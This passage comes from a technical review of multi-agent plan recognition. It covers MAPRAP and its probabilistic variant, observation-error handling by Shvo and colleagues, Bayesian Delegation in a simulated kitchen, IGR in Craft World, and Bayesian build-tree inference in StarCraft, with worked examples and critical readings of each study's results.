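Finally, MAPRAP assumes that a larger team can reach a goal at no greater cost than a smaller one, since the extra members can do nothing. This fails if, for example, every member has to acknowledge an order before the team can leave, because a team of five then needs three more acknowledgements than a team of two. Variant B starts with all five agents and removes only those whose own actions raise the cost, so it would not check whether two of them could have reached the goal at a lower cost.

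Even when adding members to a team carries no penalty, an idle agent could still belong to any team. The 2016 tests did not penalize the program for putting such agents on the wrong team before they acted.

Team Blocks satisfied all three assumptions by design. A planner generated the traces, the teams had separate blocks, and idle agents incurred no penalty. These conditions guaranteed perfect recall, so the result is little evidence of how often MAPRAP would keep the right answer elsewhere.

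### Ranking hypotheses instead of dropping them

*Probabilistic Multi-Agent Plan Recognition as Planning (P-Maprap)* (Argenta and Doyle, 2017) replaced the strict cost test with a score for each pairing of a team with a goal. The score is 1 if an optimal plan for the goal includes everything the observer has seen the team do. It falls as the team's actions add to the cost of reaching the goal, and it is 0 if those actions have made the goal impossible. The score of a complete hypothesis is the mean of its teams' scores, so a wasted action lowers the true hypothesis in the ranking but does not eliminate it.

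P-MAPRAP saves work by updating only the top-ranked hypotheses. After a new observation, it runs the planner for the teams and goals in those hypotheses. If their scores fall, others may move ahead of them, and the program updates those in turn. It stops when the score of the first-place hypothesis reflects the latest observation. This is safe if the planner finds optimal plans, because requiring a plan to include more actions can never make the best plan better. An out-of-date score can therefore be too high but never too low, so updating a lower-ranked hypothesis would not move it above the leader.

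The program can also reuse one planner result in every hypothesis that pairs the same team with the same goal, as long as teams do not interfere with each other.

Taking the mean of the team scores favors hypotheses that put idle agents on their own teams. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are working on a goal and have wasted a step, which gives them a score of 0.8, while agent 3 has done nothing. If all three are a team, the hypothesis scores 0.8. If agent 3 is a separate team with some other goal, that team scores 1, because it has done nothing that conflicts with the goal, and the mean rises to 0.9. P-MAPRAP would rank the second hypothesis higher without any evidence about agent 3. DARE's score has the same bias.

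Despite the program's name, its scores are not posteriors, since Argenta and Doyle leave out priors. They do so because rare activities are often the ones an observer most wants to find, as in surveillance. Priors could push a rare but correct hypothesis out of first place early in the trace, when there is still time to respond.

The tests of P-MAPRAP used 107 of the earlier scenarios, with 20 candidate goals in each. It took 25 percent less planning effort than variant A on average, but variant A's work roughly doubles with each added agent, so this saving would not offset even one more agent. Variant B still needed the fewest plans. Recall was again perfect. Precision was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than MAPRAP's, and accuracy was higher except with a single agent. The scoring was stricter for P-MAPRAP because it counted mistakes about agents that had not yet acted.

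These tests did not include wasteful agents, so they did not show how well the ranking handles the problem it was meant to solve. When P-MAPRAP missed half of the actions, accuracy fell less than Argenta and Doyle had expected. This was partly because an agent must pick up a block before putting it down, so either action reveals the other. The planning work fell by only 21 to 36 percent, because the program ruled out fewer hypotheses with less evidence. Missing observations would probably reduce accuracy more in a domain where one action reveals less about the next.

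In the 2023 review, Rieffer-Champlin found no other recently published method that recognizes team plans online. The planner-based alternatives run only once the trace is complete.

### Allowing for observations that are wrong

In Shvo and colleagues' work, the observer sees only the results of actions, not the actions themselves. It might see that the red truck was at depot 1 at 8:00, and it has to infer who did what between observations. Actions take time and can overlap, and the agents can have different abilities. In one of the test domains, truck drivers move crates between depots, and hoist operators load the crates onto the trucks. A truck cannot leave with a crate until a hoist has loaded it, so the observer has to consider the hoist's movements to explain the truck's.

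The user chooses which agents to ask about, and the system returns the posterior probability of each candidate goal for that group. Suppose Ann is making pasta and sauce, Bob is making a salad and Carol is making dessert, and Bob also chops the vegetables for Ann's sauce. If the user asks about Bob, the possible goals include the salad and the sauce, because he contributed to both. If the user asks about Ann and Bob together, the system excludes the dessert but does not identify which of them wants the salad. The system does not assume or infer whether agents are cooperating.

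Whether an observation counts as missing or wrong depends on the plan. For example, a reading that puts the red truck at depot 3 may be an error if the crates are going to depot 1, but useful evidence if they are going to depot 3.

### Turning the trace into a planning problem

Shvo and colleagues convert all of this into one planning problem in two steps. The first combines the agents into one by adding preconditions that specify which agent can use which object. A planner can then plan for all the agents at once, while still allowing only hoist operators to lift crates.

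In the second step, the planner must take one of two artificial actions for each observation, in the order of the trace, before it can finish. "Explain" takes no time but requires the observed fact to be true at that point in the plan. "Discard" has no such requirement but takes a long time. Every real action also takes longer than it normally would, which discourages the planner from adding actions nobody observed.

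The planner tries to minimize the makespan, which is the time from the start of the first action to the end of the last. If d is a plan's real makespan, M is the total penalty for its real actions and D is the number of discarded observations, the planner sees a makespan of

d + M + b₂ · D

where b₂ is the penalty for each discarded observation. The extra time for each real action is b₁, which the researchers set to the length of the longest action in the domain. After some experimentation, they made b₂ ten times as large. Once the planner has finished, the system removes the artificial actions and the extra time, which leaves an ordinary plan for the agents.

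These penalties favour explaining an observation over discarding it. Suppose the longest action takes 10 minutes, and a faulty sensor reports the red truck at depot 3. Driving there and back takes two 10-minute trips. With the penalty, each trip counts as 20 minutes, so the detour adds 40 minutes, while discarding the reading adds 100. The planner therefore includes a detour that never happened. No action can count for more than 20 minutes, so the planner will discard a reading only if explaining it requires at least five more actions in a row. If the truck would otherwise have been idle, the detour may not lengthen the plan.

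### Three ways to compute the posterior

Shvo and colleagues compare three ways of turning plans into probabilities. The delta approach uses Ramírez and Geffner's formula, with makespans in place of costs. It has no "discard" action, so it must explain every observation, including wrong ones.

The diverse approach runs a planner once and asks for ten plans that fit the trace and differ from each other by a minimum amount. Each plan can achieve any of the candidate goals. If V(π) is the makespan of plan π with its penalties, the plan's weight is

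1 − β′ · V(π) / ΣV

where ΣV is the sum over all the plans and β′ is a positive constant. The system adds up the weights of the plans for each goal and scales the totals so that they sum to 1. If all goals have the same prior, these are the posteriors.

This formula can give a goal with several plans a higher posterior than a goal with one better plan. Suppose β′ = 1 and the planner finds one plan for goal A, with a value of 20, and two for goal B, with values of 30 and 50. The weights are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, so A has a posterior of 0.4 and B has 0.6, although A has the shortest plan. If the planner happens to find no plan for a goal, that goal has a posterior of zero.

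The hybrid approach avoids this second problem by generating a few plans for each goal separately, so that every goal has at least one, and then combining them with the same formula. However, the posteriors can be very close together. For example, if four goals have one plan each, with values of 10, 20, 20 and 30, their posteriors are 0.29, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.21. The ranking is sensible, but the probabilities barely distinguish a goal from one whose plan is three times as long.

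### Accuracy and time-outs

In *An AI Planning-Based Approach to the Multi-Agent Plan Recognition Problem (Preliminary Report)*, Shvo, Sohrabi and McIlraith (2017) created new benchmarks by combining features of existing planning problems. The domains were Depots, which has trucks and hoists; ZenoTravel, in which planes carry passengers between cities; Rovers, in which vehicles collect samples on another planet; and Satellites, in which satellites with different equipment share a list of observation tasks. The original versions did not always handle simultaneous actions properly. For example, the researchers had to stop two rovers from collecting the same rock at the same time.

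Each problem had four candidate goals. The observer received 10, 40, 70 or 100 percent of the sampled observations, and in some versions the researchers added about 12 percent more at random. They stopped any run that reached 30 minutes. The table shows how many problems each approach finished, whether or not its answer was right:

| Domain | Observations | Delta | Diverse | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
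| Depots | Reliable | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Depots | Unreliable | 81 of 220 | 146 of 220 | 160 of 220 |
| ZenoTravel | Reliable | 9 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| ZenoTravel | Unreliable | 83 of 198 | 90 of 198 | 152 of 198 |
| Rovers | Reliable | 2 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| Rovers | Unreliable | 52 of 209 | 154 of 209 | 207 of 209 |
| Satellites | Reliable | 18 of 19 | 14 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
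| Satellites | Unreliable | 198 of 209 | 173 of 209 | 204 of 209 |

With unreliable observations, delta finished 50 percent of the problems overall, diverse 67 percent and hybrid 86 percent. Long traces were often harder than short ones because the planner had to account for more observations, so removing observations sometimes improved the results. The choice of planner was limited because the others the researchers tried either timed out on most problems or could not read the converted versions.

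Shvo and colleagues found that delta was the most likely of the approaches to rank the true goal first when observations were reliable. But they averaged each approach's results only over the problems it finished, and delta finished just two in Rovers. Its advantage may partly come from being scored on easier problems.

The hybrid approach had the best coverage, the share of problems in which the true goal's posterior was above 0.03. In the preliminary report, coverage with reliable observations was 82 percent for hybrid, 56 percent for diverse and 34 percent for delta; with unreliable observations, it was 88, 52 and 21 percent, respectively. The 0.03 threshold is easy to exceed for a method that generates plans for all four goals and tends to give them similar posteriors. How often the true goal ranks first matters more for an observer that has to act on its first choice.

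The plans that produced the traces were not optimal, which made recognition harder because all three approaches treat a detour as evidence against a goal. The agents in the preliminary experiments also shared a single goal, so the experiments did not test the approaches on independent or competing groups.

The system did better at recognizing the goals of individual agents. It first finds the most likely plan for everyone, because Shvo and colleagues found that they could not apply their three approaches directly to individual agents. It then keeps only the actions of the chosen agent and of any agents that interact with it, treats the effects of these actions as a new trace, and applies the delta approach. A mistake in the joint plan therefore becomes part of the evidence about the individual. With reliable observations, the system ranked the true goal first in 92 percent of ZenoTravel problems,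 93 percent in Depots, 97 percent in Satellites and 100 percent in Rovers, compared with 25 percent for a random choice among the four goals.

Rieffer-Champlin concludes that planner-based methods usually handle a wider range of problems than library-based ones but often do not scale as well. The exact cover experiments, in which many runs also reached their time limit, suggest that the difference depends on the problem.

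### Agents with false beliefs

All of these methods assume the agents know the state of the world. An agent with a false belief may do something that looks pointless to the observer but makes sense given that belief. *Broadening the Scope of Multi-Agent Plan Recognition*, Shvo's master's thesis, treats false beliefs and unreliable observations as separate extensions.

*Epistemic Plan Recognition* (Shvo, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who buys a cake for a party but has the wrong address. An observer who thinks she knows the right address cannot explain her route, but one who knows about the mistake can see that her plan would get the cake to the party if her beliefs were true. Such a plan is called ill-formed. A plan is incoherent if it would fail even under the beliefs that the observer attributes to the agent, as when Alice buys the cake and throws it away. A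 helpful observer can correct Alice's mistake in the first case, but in the second it should question its own understanding of her beliefs.

Goals can also concern beliefs. If Alice wants to surprise her friend Eve, the cake must be at the party without Eve knowing. Hiding it in a bag helps achieve this goal but is unnecessary if Alice only wants to deliver the cake.

The method again uses "explain" actions and the delta formula, with two planner runs for each goal. It replaces the ordinary planner with an epistemic planner, which tracks what each agent believes, including beliefs about other agents' beliefs. The planner looks for a plan after which the agent believes it has reached its goal, whether or not it has. This version has no "discard" action, so it does not handle wrong observations the way the 2018 system does.

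Shvo and colleagues tested three epistemic planners on problems with seven candidate goals, in which one agent moves between rooms and shares information. With planners that guarantee optimal plans, the true goal was always among the top choices when at least 40 percent of the observations were available, counting only runs that finished. With only 10 percent of the observations, it was among the top choices in 85 to 100 percent of problems. With a faster planner that lacks the guarantee, the true goal was among the top choices in only 32 to 88 percent of problems, depending on the setting.

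Tracking beliefs about beliefs can take a lot of computation. In a small problem with 10 percent of the observations, one planner took 1.7 seconds when it tracked one level of belief and 549 seconds when it tracked three. Another planner took less than half a second in both cases but reached the 30-minute limit on larger problems with complete observations. In the most general form of epistemic planning, no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists.

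The researchers also simulated a search for help to test how much an observer's assumptions about another agent's beliefs matter. Eve needs help and walks toward where she thinks Alice is, but Alice has moved without Eve knowing. Bob watches and tries to infer Eve's destination. Across 20 problems, a version of Bob that knew about Eve's mistake ranked her true destination first 90 percent of the time after seeing 10 percent of her actions, and 100 percent of the time after seeing 30 percent. A version that thought Eve knew Alice's new location was right only 10 and 15 percent of the time at the same points. The researchers gave each version of Bob its beliefs about Eve, so the test does not show how an observer could discover her mistake from her actions.

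## Inferring a teammate's task while working alongside

Unlike the outside observers described so far, an agent working alongside others has to act before it is sure what they are doing, and its actions affect what they do next. *Too Many Cooks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, where two or three cooks prepare a dish without talking. Each cook runs its own copy of an algorithm called Bayesian Delegation, with no central controller and no training together.

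All the cooks know the recipe and see everything that happens in the kitchen, but not which step each of the others has chosen. Inferring that step is a narrower problem than the ones DARE and MAPRAP address, because all the cooks are on the same side and know the final goal.

### Task allocations as hypotheses

A recipe consists of subtasks that each bring two things together, such as a tomato and a knife or a full plate and the delivery point. Preconditions limit the order of subtasks but leave some choice. Once the cooks have chopped the tomato and lettuce for a salad, they can combine them before plating, plate the tomato first, or plate the lettuce first.

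A hypothesis is a task allocation, which assigns every cook a subtask that can start now. Cooks assigned the same subtask work on it together. Two cooks with two open subtasks have four possible allocations, two in which they work separately and two in which they work together. With four open subtasks, three cooks have 64 allocations and ten cooks have more than a million.

Each cook computes a prior over allocations from the state of the kitchen. An allocation gets a prior of zero if any of its subtasks can't start yet. The others get a prior proportional to the sum of 1/V over their subtasks, where V is the estimated effort needed to finish the subtask, so allocations the cooks can complete quickly start out more likely. Each cook recomputes the prior whenever the set of open subtasks changes.

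The likelihood assumes that each cook is approximately rational:

P(actions | state, allocation) ∝ Π exp(β · Q(Tᵢ, aᵢ))

The product is over all the cooks. Tᵢ is the subtask the allocation gives cook i, aᵢ is the action cook i took, and Q is the value of taking that action and then finishing the subtask as well as possible. In the kitchen, Q is the negative of the remaining cost, which is 1 per time step plus 0.1 per movement. A planner estimates Q. β has the same role as in Ramírez and Geffner's formula, but this formula scores each action separately, so a cook can update its beliefs by multiplying in one new factor per time step.

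### One update with two cooks

Suppose the tomato is to the left of both cooks, the lettuce is to the right, and each cook can only step left or right. A cook who steps the wrong way has to step back. That wastes two moves at 1.1 each, so Q is 2.2 lower for the wrong step. With β = 1.3, the value Wu and colleagues used, the correct step is e^(1.3 × 2.2), or about 17.5, times as likely as the wrong one, which gives probabilities of 0.946 and 0.054.

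Cook 1 now steps left and cook 2 steps right. With equal priors, the update is:

| Cook 1's subtask | Cook 2's subtask | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | Lettuce | 0.25 | 0.946 × 0.946 | 0.895 |
| Tomato | Tomato | 0.25 | 0.946 × 0.054 | 0.051 |
| Lettuce | Lettuce | 0.25 | 0.054 × 0.946 | 0.051 |
| Lettuce | Tomato | 0.25 | 0.054 × 0.054 | 0.003 |

If cook 2 had taken a step that was equally useful for both vegetables, the top two allocations would have tied at 0.473. The observer would know that cook 1 was after the tomato, but not whether cook 2 meant to help, and a less even prior would decide. (The example scores cooks who share a subtask as if each worked alone. The real program plans for them jointly.)

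### From belief to action

Each cook picks the most likely allocation of subtasks and does its own part. If the others have different subtasks, it predicts each one's moves as if everyone else were standing still, then plans its own route around them. If another cook shares its subtask, it plans as if a single controller moved them both and carries out its own half of the plan. This joint planning leads the cooks to pass food across a counter.

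Each cook infers its own subtask from the same public record it uses to infer the others' subtasks, and ignores what it privately intended a moment ago. This discards information, but all the cooks then reason from the same evidence and tend to settle on the same allocation of subtasks. They can still disagree because each runs its own planner, which explores at random.

The cook also acts on the top allocation however small its lead, so a lead of 0.30 to 0.29 has the same effect as certainty. This can hurt performance. *MindZero* (2026), a study of assistants that infer a person's goal as they help, notes that late inference limits the help an assistant can give, but also predicts large penalties when an assistant helps toward the wrong goal and has to change course. The helper in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) commits to a goal only when its probability passes a threshold, and can wait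 for more information until then.

### Completion times and wasted actions

Wu and colleagues used three kitchens. In one, the cooks could walk freely between the two sides; in another, they had to pass through a narrow gap; and in the third, a counter confined each cook to one side. The recipes were a chopped tomato, a tomato and a lettuce served separately, and a salad. Runs ended after 100 time steps if the cooks had not finished.

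They compared Bayesian Delegation with four other kinds of cook. Uniform Priors gives every possible allocation the same prior but updates its beliefs normally. Fixed Beliefs starts with the informed prior but never updates it in response to the others' actions. Divide and Conquer rules out sharing a subtask, and Greedy takes whichever subtask it can finish fastest, ignoring the other cooks. The table shows averages over the nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, with 20 runs of each. A "shuffle" is an action that undoes the previous one, such as stepping left and then right.

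| Cook | Time steps, two cooks | Subtasks completed | Shuffles | Time steps, three cooks | Subtasks completed | Shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 98% | 1.0 | 34.5 | 96% | 1.6 |
| Fixed Beliefs | 37.6 | 95% | 2.6 | 41.3 | 92% | 1.6 |
| Uniform Priors | 50.4 | 94% | 5.3 | 56.8 | 91% | 5.0 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 57% | 17.2 | 75.9 | 62% | 12.0 |
| Divide and Conquer | 71.6 | 61% | 13.1 | 67.2 | 67% | 4.9 |

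All five did about equally well on the easiest problem, a single tomato in the open kitchen. Greedy and Divide and Conquer failed in the fully divided kitchen because passing food across the counter requires two cooks to share a subtask, which neither can represent.

### Did the inference make the difference?

In Wu and colleagues' ablations, knowing which division of labour would be efficient mattered much more than watching what the partner did. Removing the informed prior added 15 time steps. Fixed Beliefs, which differs from Bayesian Delegation only in ignoring what the others do, was just 2.3 time steps slower with two cooks, about the standard error of the difference. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that inferring others' mental states is central to this kind of teamwork.

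Watching teammates mattered more with three cooks, where Fixed Beliefs was 6.8 steps slower than Bayesian Delegation. It also helped with the salad in the fully divided kitchen, where neither cook can do everything and the two must agree on the order of steps. Cooks that did not learn from each other often got stuck there, each holding an item that had to be combined with the other's. Bayesian Delegation could break the deadlock because one cook would give way.

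Testing teams of identical cooks also understates how useful watching is, since cooks with the same prior often agree without it. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the preprint of the same study, gives times for mixed pairs. With a Greedy partner, Bayesian Delegation took 58.9 steps, Uniform Priors 60.7 and Fixed Beliefs 63.3. Averaged over all unlike partners, the times were 48.3, 48.8 and 50.0, in the same order, with standard errors of about 0.8. Bayesian Delegation was the best partner for an unfamiliar cook by only a small margin, and a poor partner added far more steps than good inference saved.

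None of these figures measures how often a cook correctly inferred its partner's subtask. The closest test measured how well the program's beliefs matched people's, not whether they were correct. Forty-five participants watched six short scenes of two cooks and rated how likely each allocation was, making 51 judgements each. In one scene, a cook puts a tomato on the counter, perhaps to pass it on for plating or to free its hands for the lettuce. A few steps later, the first explanation becomes more likely. Bayesian Delegation's beliefs correlated more strongly with the average human judgements than those of the other four models, but the researchers had chosen β to maximize this correlation.

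### Who is cooperating with whom

The cooks in Bayesian Delegation know they are all on the same side. The method builds on *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019), in which a program infers who is on whose side. That program observes the agents without acting alongside them, and its hypotheses describe how each agent takes the others into account when it plans.

The program builds these hypotheses from three operations. In best response, an agent maximizes its own reward and treats the others' behaviour as fixed. In joint planning, a group plans as if one controller moved all its members to maximize their combined reward. The third, REPLACE, takes agents whose behaviour the program has already worked out and makes them part of the environment, which leaves a game with fewer players. To model A and B teaming up against C, for example, the program can assume some simple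 behaviour for C, replace C, and plan jointly for A and B in the remaining two-player game. It can then replace A and B to find C's best response to them. The observer scores each hypothesis with the same exponential formula as Bayesian Delegation.

Under this definition, agents are a team if their actions make sense as a single plan for their combined reward. This avoids DARE's mistake with the guard and the burglar, because locking the door makes the burglar worse off, which is evidence that they aren't a team.

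Shum and colleagues tested the program on a hunting game with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hare is worth 1 point to whoever catches it. A stag is worth 20 points, split among the hunters who catch it, but at least two hunters must enter its square at the same time. The game ends with the first catch. A hunter with a partner therefore has good reason to go after a stag, while one who expects no help should settle for a hare.

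Thirty-seven people watched nine scenes of three moves each and rated how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. The program's estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the average ratings. One move was often enough to reveal a team, and when a hunter who seemed to be closing in on a stag turned toward a hare at the last moment, both the ratings and the estimates shifted. The program's estimates were usually more confident than people's. In one scene, people recognized a team sooner than the program did, and giving the program a higher prior on cooperation brought its estimates closer to their ratings.

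The program achieved the 0.90 correlation by averaging over all the hypotheses, weighted by probability. When it used only the best hypothesis, the correlation fell to 0.86 and the typical error rose from 0.18 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. A second experiment asked people to predict the hunters' next moves. The program's predictions correlated with theirs at 0.74, compared with 0.38 for a model that had best response but no joint planning.

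In all nine scenes, cooperating meant converging on the same stag. Shum and colleagues suggest testing games where agents can open doors for each other or block each other's way, because an observer of those games could not identify the teams just by noticing who is moving closer together.

### Planning around another agent's goals

In *Multi-Agent Intention Recognition and Progression*, Dann, Yao and colleagues (2023) study an agent that has its own goals and shares an environment with another agent, which may be pursuing several goals at once. They test in Craft World, a grid where agents collect wood, iron and grass and turn them into items such as planks and axes. Materials are scarce, so an agent that can predict what the other will take can plan around it.

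Their program, IGR, first uses reinforcement learning to learn a Q-function for each possible goal. The Q-function estimates how much reward each action will lead to, and IGR converts these estimates into the probability that an agent with that goal would take each action. After each observed action, IGR calculates each goal's divergence, which is minus the logarithm of the action's probability under that goal. The divergence is 0.7 for a probability of 50 percent and 4.6 for 1 percent. IGR keeps a moving average of each goal's divergence that favours recent steps, and accepts every goal whose average is within 2.5 of the lowest. Since e^2.5 is about 12, a goal is accepted if the recent actions were, on average, at least a twelfth as likely under it as under the best-fitting goal.

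This avoids learning a separate function for every set of goals. Craft World has nine items, so there are 512 possible sets, but IGR needs only nine functions. The drawback is that it may miss a goal the other agent has not started on. In one example, the other agent wants an axe, a bridge and a bed. When the agent collects iron, IGR rates the bed as very unlikely, because a bed needs no iron. That estimate rises again as the agent goes on to collect wood.

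IGR chooses its own actions by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures for each option, averages the results and spends more time on the more promising options. In these simulations, the other agent pursues the inferred goal with the highest value until it reaches that goal or no longer can, then moves on to the next. Recognition takes less than a millisecond per decision, and the search takes about 4.5 seconds.

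Dann and colleagues tested ten scenarios in which the agents were allied, opposed or indifferent to each other. They paired IGR with four kinds of agent and ran 500 random worlds for each pairing. Each crafted or gathered goal item was worth one point. On average, IGR scored 0.79 points more than a similar planner that ignored the other agent, and 0.20 less than one that was given the other agent's goals. Inferring the goals therefore provided about 80 percent of the benefit of knowing them. In the three allied scenarios, where the score counts both agents' items, these differences work out to about 0.52 and 0.19.

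These scores depend on more than goal recognition. In the published tables, IGR beat the planner given the true goals in nine of the 40 pairings, which better inference cannot explain. Dann and colleagues attribute this to how the two planners simulate the other agent, which pursues all its goals together in the informed planner's simulations but one at a time in IGR's. Testing IGR with the true goals and no other changes would have isolated the value of recognition.

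Inferring goals helped even when the inferences were wrong. In one scenario, the other agent wanted only sticks, but the researchers left sticks off IGR's list of possible goals. IGR still beat the planner that ignored the other agent, by 3.04 points to 2.32 in one pairing, probably because the list included planks, which also require wood. An agent that only needs to know which resources are about to run out can do well without identifying the other agent's exact goal.

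### Getting a partner to show its goal

An agent can also steer its partner into a situation where the partner's next action will help reveal their goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) calls these situations critical decision points. To find them, the program predicts the person's next action under each candidate goal, measures how much the predictions differ for every pair of goals, and adds up the differences. If the person would fetch a pan next whatever they were cooking, the total is zero, and seeing them fetch it reveals nothing about their goal.

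The robot looks ahead for a move that is useful for many recipes and leads toward a point where the person's next step will reveal which one they are making. In one example, it can't tell whether the person is making a parfait or oatmeal, so it fetches a spoon, which both require. That leaves the person to fetch either sugar or salt, and choosing sugar shows that they are making a parfait.

Ghose and colleagues tested this method with 30 recipes, in simulation and with a physical robot, and report that it identified the goal earlier and more accurately than Bayesian Delegation. They explain that Bayesian Delegation works poorly when many recipes share steps. It was also being used outside its original setting, in which Wu and colleagues' cooks all knew the recipe. The new method has limits too, because it assumes that the person and the robot take turns and that the person never changes goals.

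### Measuring inference apart from the score

Some recent studies of unfamiliar partners measure both what the agent inferred and how well the team did. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a person and a robot build a block structure together, and each sees only one side of the target. A language model predicts what the person would do given each of four possible views, compares these predictions with what the person did, and updates the robot's belief about which view the person has. The average probability of the true view started at 0.25 and rose after each of two updates. Teams took 5.2 steps on average when the robot's planner used these beliefs and 6.4 when the same planner did not. This is the kind of ablation that Dann and colleagues' comparison lacks, but with only five participants,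 a difference of 1.2 steps could easily be chance.

*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) measures how well an agent infers what a new partner can do, rather than what it wants. Errors in these inferences fell almost to zero within five tasks. Over a longer series of tasks, the share of actions that needed correcting fell from about 75 percent to under 30 percent with one type of partner and under 5 percent with another. Some corrections were still needed even when both agents agreed on who should do what, because they disagreed about the order.

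Two agents can also get in each other's way because they differ in how far ahead they think about each other. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes two cooks approaching the same pot. A partner that ignores the other cook's plans walks into the same square, while one that anticipates them stays put. The agent in that study uses such moments to infer which kind of partner it has.

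Correct beliefs are also of little use to an agent that cannot act on them. On the harder tasks in *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for agents in simulated environments, the model Gemini-Pro correctly answered 63 percent of questions about what others believed but completed only 7 percent of the tasks.

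## Recognizing an opponent who is partly hidden or misleading

The cooks in Wu and colleagues' kitchen could see everything their partners did. In StarCraft, a 1998 strategy game in which players build bases and armies to destroy each other, a "fog of war" hides everything outside the view of a player's own units. To find out what the opponent is building, a player has to send a scout, which the opponent will try to kill. Unlike in the hunting game, the player knows who the opponent is, so it doesn't have to infer who is competing with whom. It also won't mistake interference for teamwork, as DARE does.

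### Inferring a base from a few buildings

In *A Bayesian Model for Plan Recognition in RTS Games applied to StarCraft*, Synnaeve and Bessière (2011) infer the opponent's build tree, the set of buildings it has constructed so far. Buildings reveal a player's plans because each type of unit requires certain buildings, and buildings are easier to spot than units.

The model has one variable for the build tree and one for the time in seconds. Each kind of building also has a yes-or-no variable, which becomes true when the observer sees the building and stays true even if the building is later lost. A coherence variable links these sightings to the build tree. If B is a build tree, t is the time and O is the set of buildings seen so far, the posterior is

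P(B | t, O) ∝ P(t | B) · P(B) · c(B, O)

where c(B, O) is 1 if B includes every building in O, and 0 if it does not.

Synnaeve and Bessière gave every build tree the same prior, P(B). They learned P(t | B) from replays, which are recordings of finished games that show both bases in full. For each build tree, the program fits a bell curve to the times when players had it. The curve starts out wide, so a single unusual game can't make the observer overconfident about a rare build tree. The program learns from about 1,000 replays in a tenth of a second, and the replays don't need to be labeled by hand.

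The game's rules allow roughly 500 to 1,600 build trees for each of its three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg), even without duplicate buildings. Many of these would be absurd in a competitive game, so the observer considers only those that appear in its replays: 810 for Terran, 346 for Protoss and 261 for Zerg. Like a plan library, this list leaves out any build tree that an opponent is the first to use.

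Suppose a Protoss player is using one of two openings. The attacking opening has a pylon and two gateways, and the technology opening has a pylon, one gateway and a cybernetics core. In the replays, players have the first set of buildings at 140 seconds on average and the second at 170, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds for both. After 150 seconds, a scout has seen the pylon and one gateway. Both openings include these buildings, so only the time distinguishes the openings. The attacking opening has a posterior probability of 0.59 and the technology opening 0.41.

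If the scout now sees a cybernetics core, the observer rules out the attacking opening. If the scout sees nothing new, the technology opening remains possible, because the core may be in a part of the base the scout never reached. The probabilities still change as time passes without further sightings, and at 170 seconds the technology opening has a posterior of 0.75.

### When a missing building is evidence

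This rule treats a scout that searched the whole base the same as one that died at the entrance. *Inferring Strategies from Limited Reconnaissance in Real-time Strategy Games* (2012) addresses this with a model that also accounts for scouting effort. The model tracks the opponent's likely number of units with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about the hidden state and gives more weight to those that fit the observations.

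Suppose the scout in the example had an 80 percent chance of finding a cybernetics core if there was one. Finding none at 150 seconds should then raise the posterior probability of the attacking opening from 0.59 to 0.88. With only a 10 percent chance of finding one, the posterior should rise to 0.62. Synnaeve and Bessière's model would leave it at 0.59 in both cases.

Their model also treats every sighting as correct. If the observer mistakes another building for a core, the model rules out the true opening. The paper calls its observations noisy, but its tests removed sightings without adding false ones.

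### How much of the base the model recovered

Synnaeve and Bessière used 8,806 replays of highly skilled players, with nine-tenths for learning and the rest for testing. They measured errors by distance: each missing or extra building adds 1, so one building mistaken for another adds 2. They also measured how many buildings ahead the program could predict before its error exceeded a limit. The table shows averages for the most probable build tree:

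| Sightings removed | Distance from the true build tree | Buildings ahead, error of at most 1 | Buildings ahead, error of at most 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 1.19 | 3.64 |
| 20% | 0.61 | 0.90 | 2.87 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.49 | 1.97 |
| 80% | 1.13 | 0.16 | 1.28 |

With four-fifths of the sightings removed, the program could still reconstruct most of the current base, because only a few build trees are common at any given time. But it almost lost its ability to predict the next building. An average error of about one building can also matter a great deal if that building allows a surprise attack.

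The same researchers' *A Bayesian Model for Opening Prediction in RTS Games* infers named openings instead of sets of buildings. This requires labelled replays, so they labelled them using key features of each opening and expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating the labels and updating the model that produced them. Parra and Garrido report in *Bayesian Networks for Micromanagement Decision Imitation in the RTS Game Starcraft* that the researchers applied the model to 9,316 game logs and that it still performed well when they removed observations.

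### What real fog of war hides

As in DARE's tests, random gaps are easier than real ones, since StarCraft players can put their most revealing buildings where a scout is unlikely to reach them. Cho, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Investigation of the Effect of “Fog of War”*, replayed recorded games and logged only what each player could see at the time. They used games between two Protoss players and three strategies: Three Gateway, Observer and Dark Templar. Their best method was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The table shows how often it identified the strategy, compared with always guessing the most common one:

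| Game | Time | Accuracy without fog | Accuracy with fog | Always guessing the most common strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human against human | 250 seconds | 68.1% | 56.4% | 48.2% |
| Human against human | 500 seconds | 90.9% | 67.4% | 48.2% |
| Program against program | 250 seconds | 82.0% | 67.1% | 63.3% |
| Program against program | 500 seconds | 91.2% | 72.8% | 63.3% |
| Human against the program Xelnaga | 250 seconds | 69.8% | 72.1% | 76.7% |
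| Human against the program Xelnaga | 500 seconds | 76.7% | 72.1% | 76.7% |

In games between people, the fog of war reduced accuracy by 12 percentage points 250 seconds in and by 23 points at 500 seconds. At 250 seconds, a random forest trained on replays was 18 points more accurate than rules written by experts, but by 500 seconds it was 6 points less accurate.

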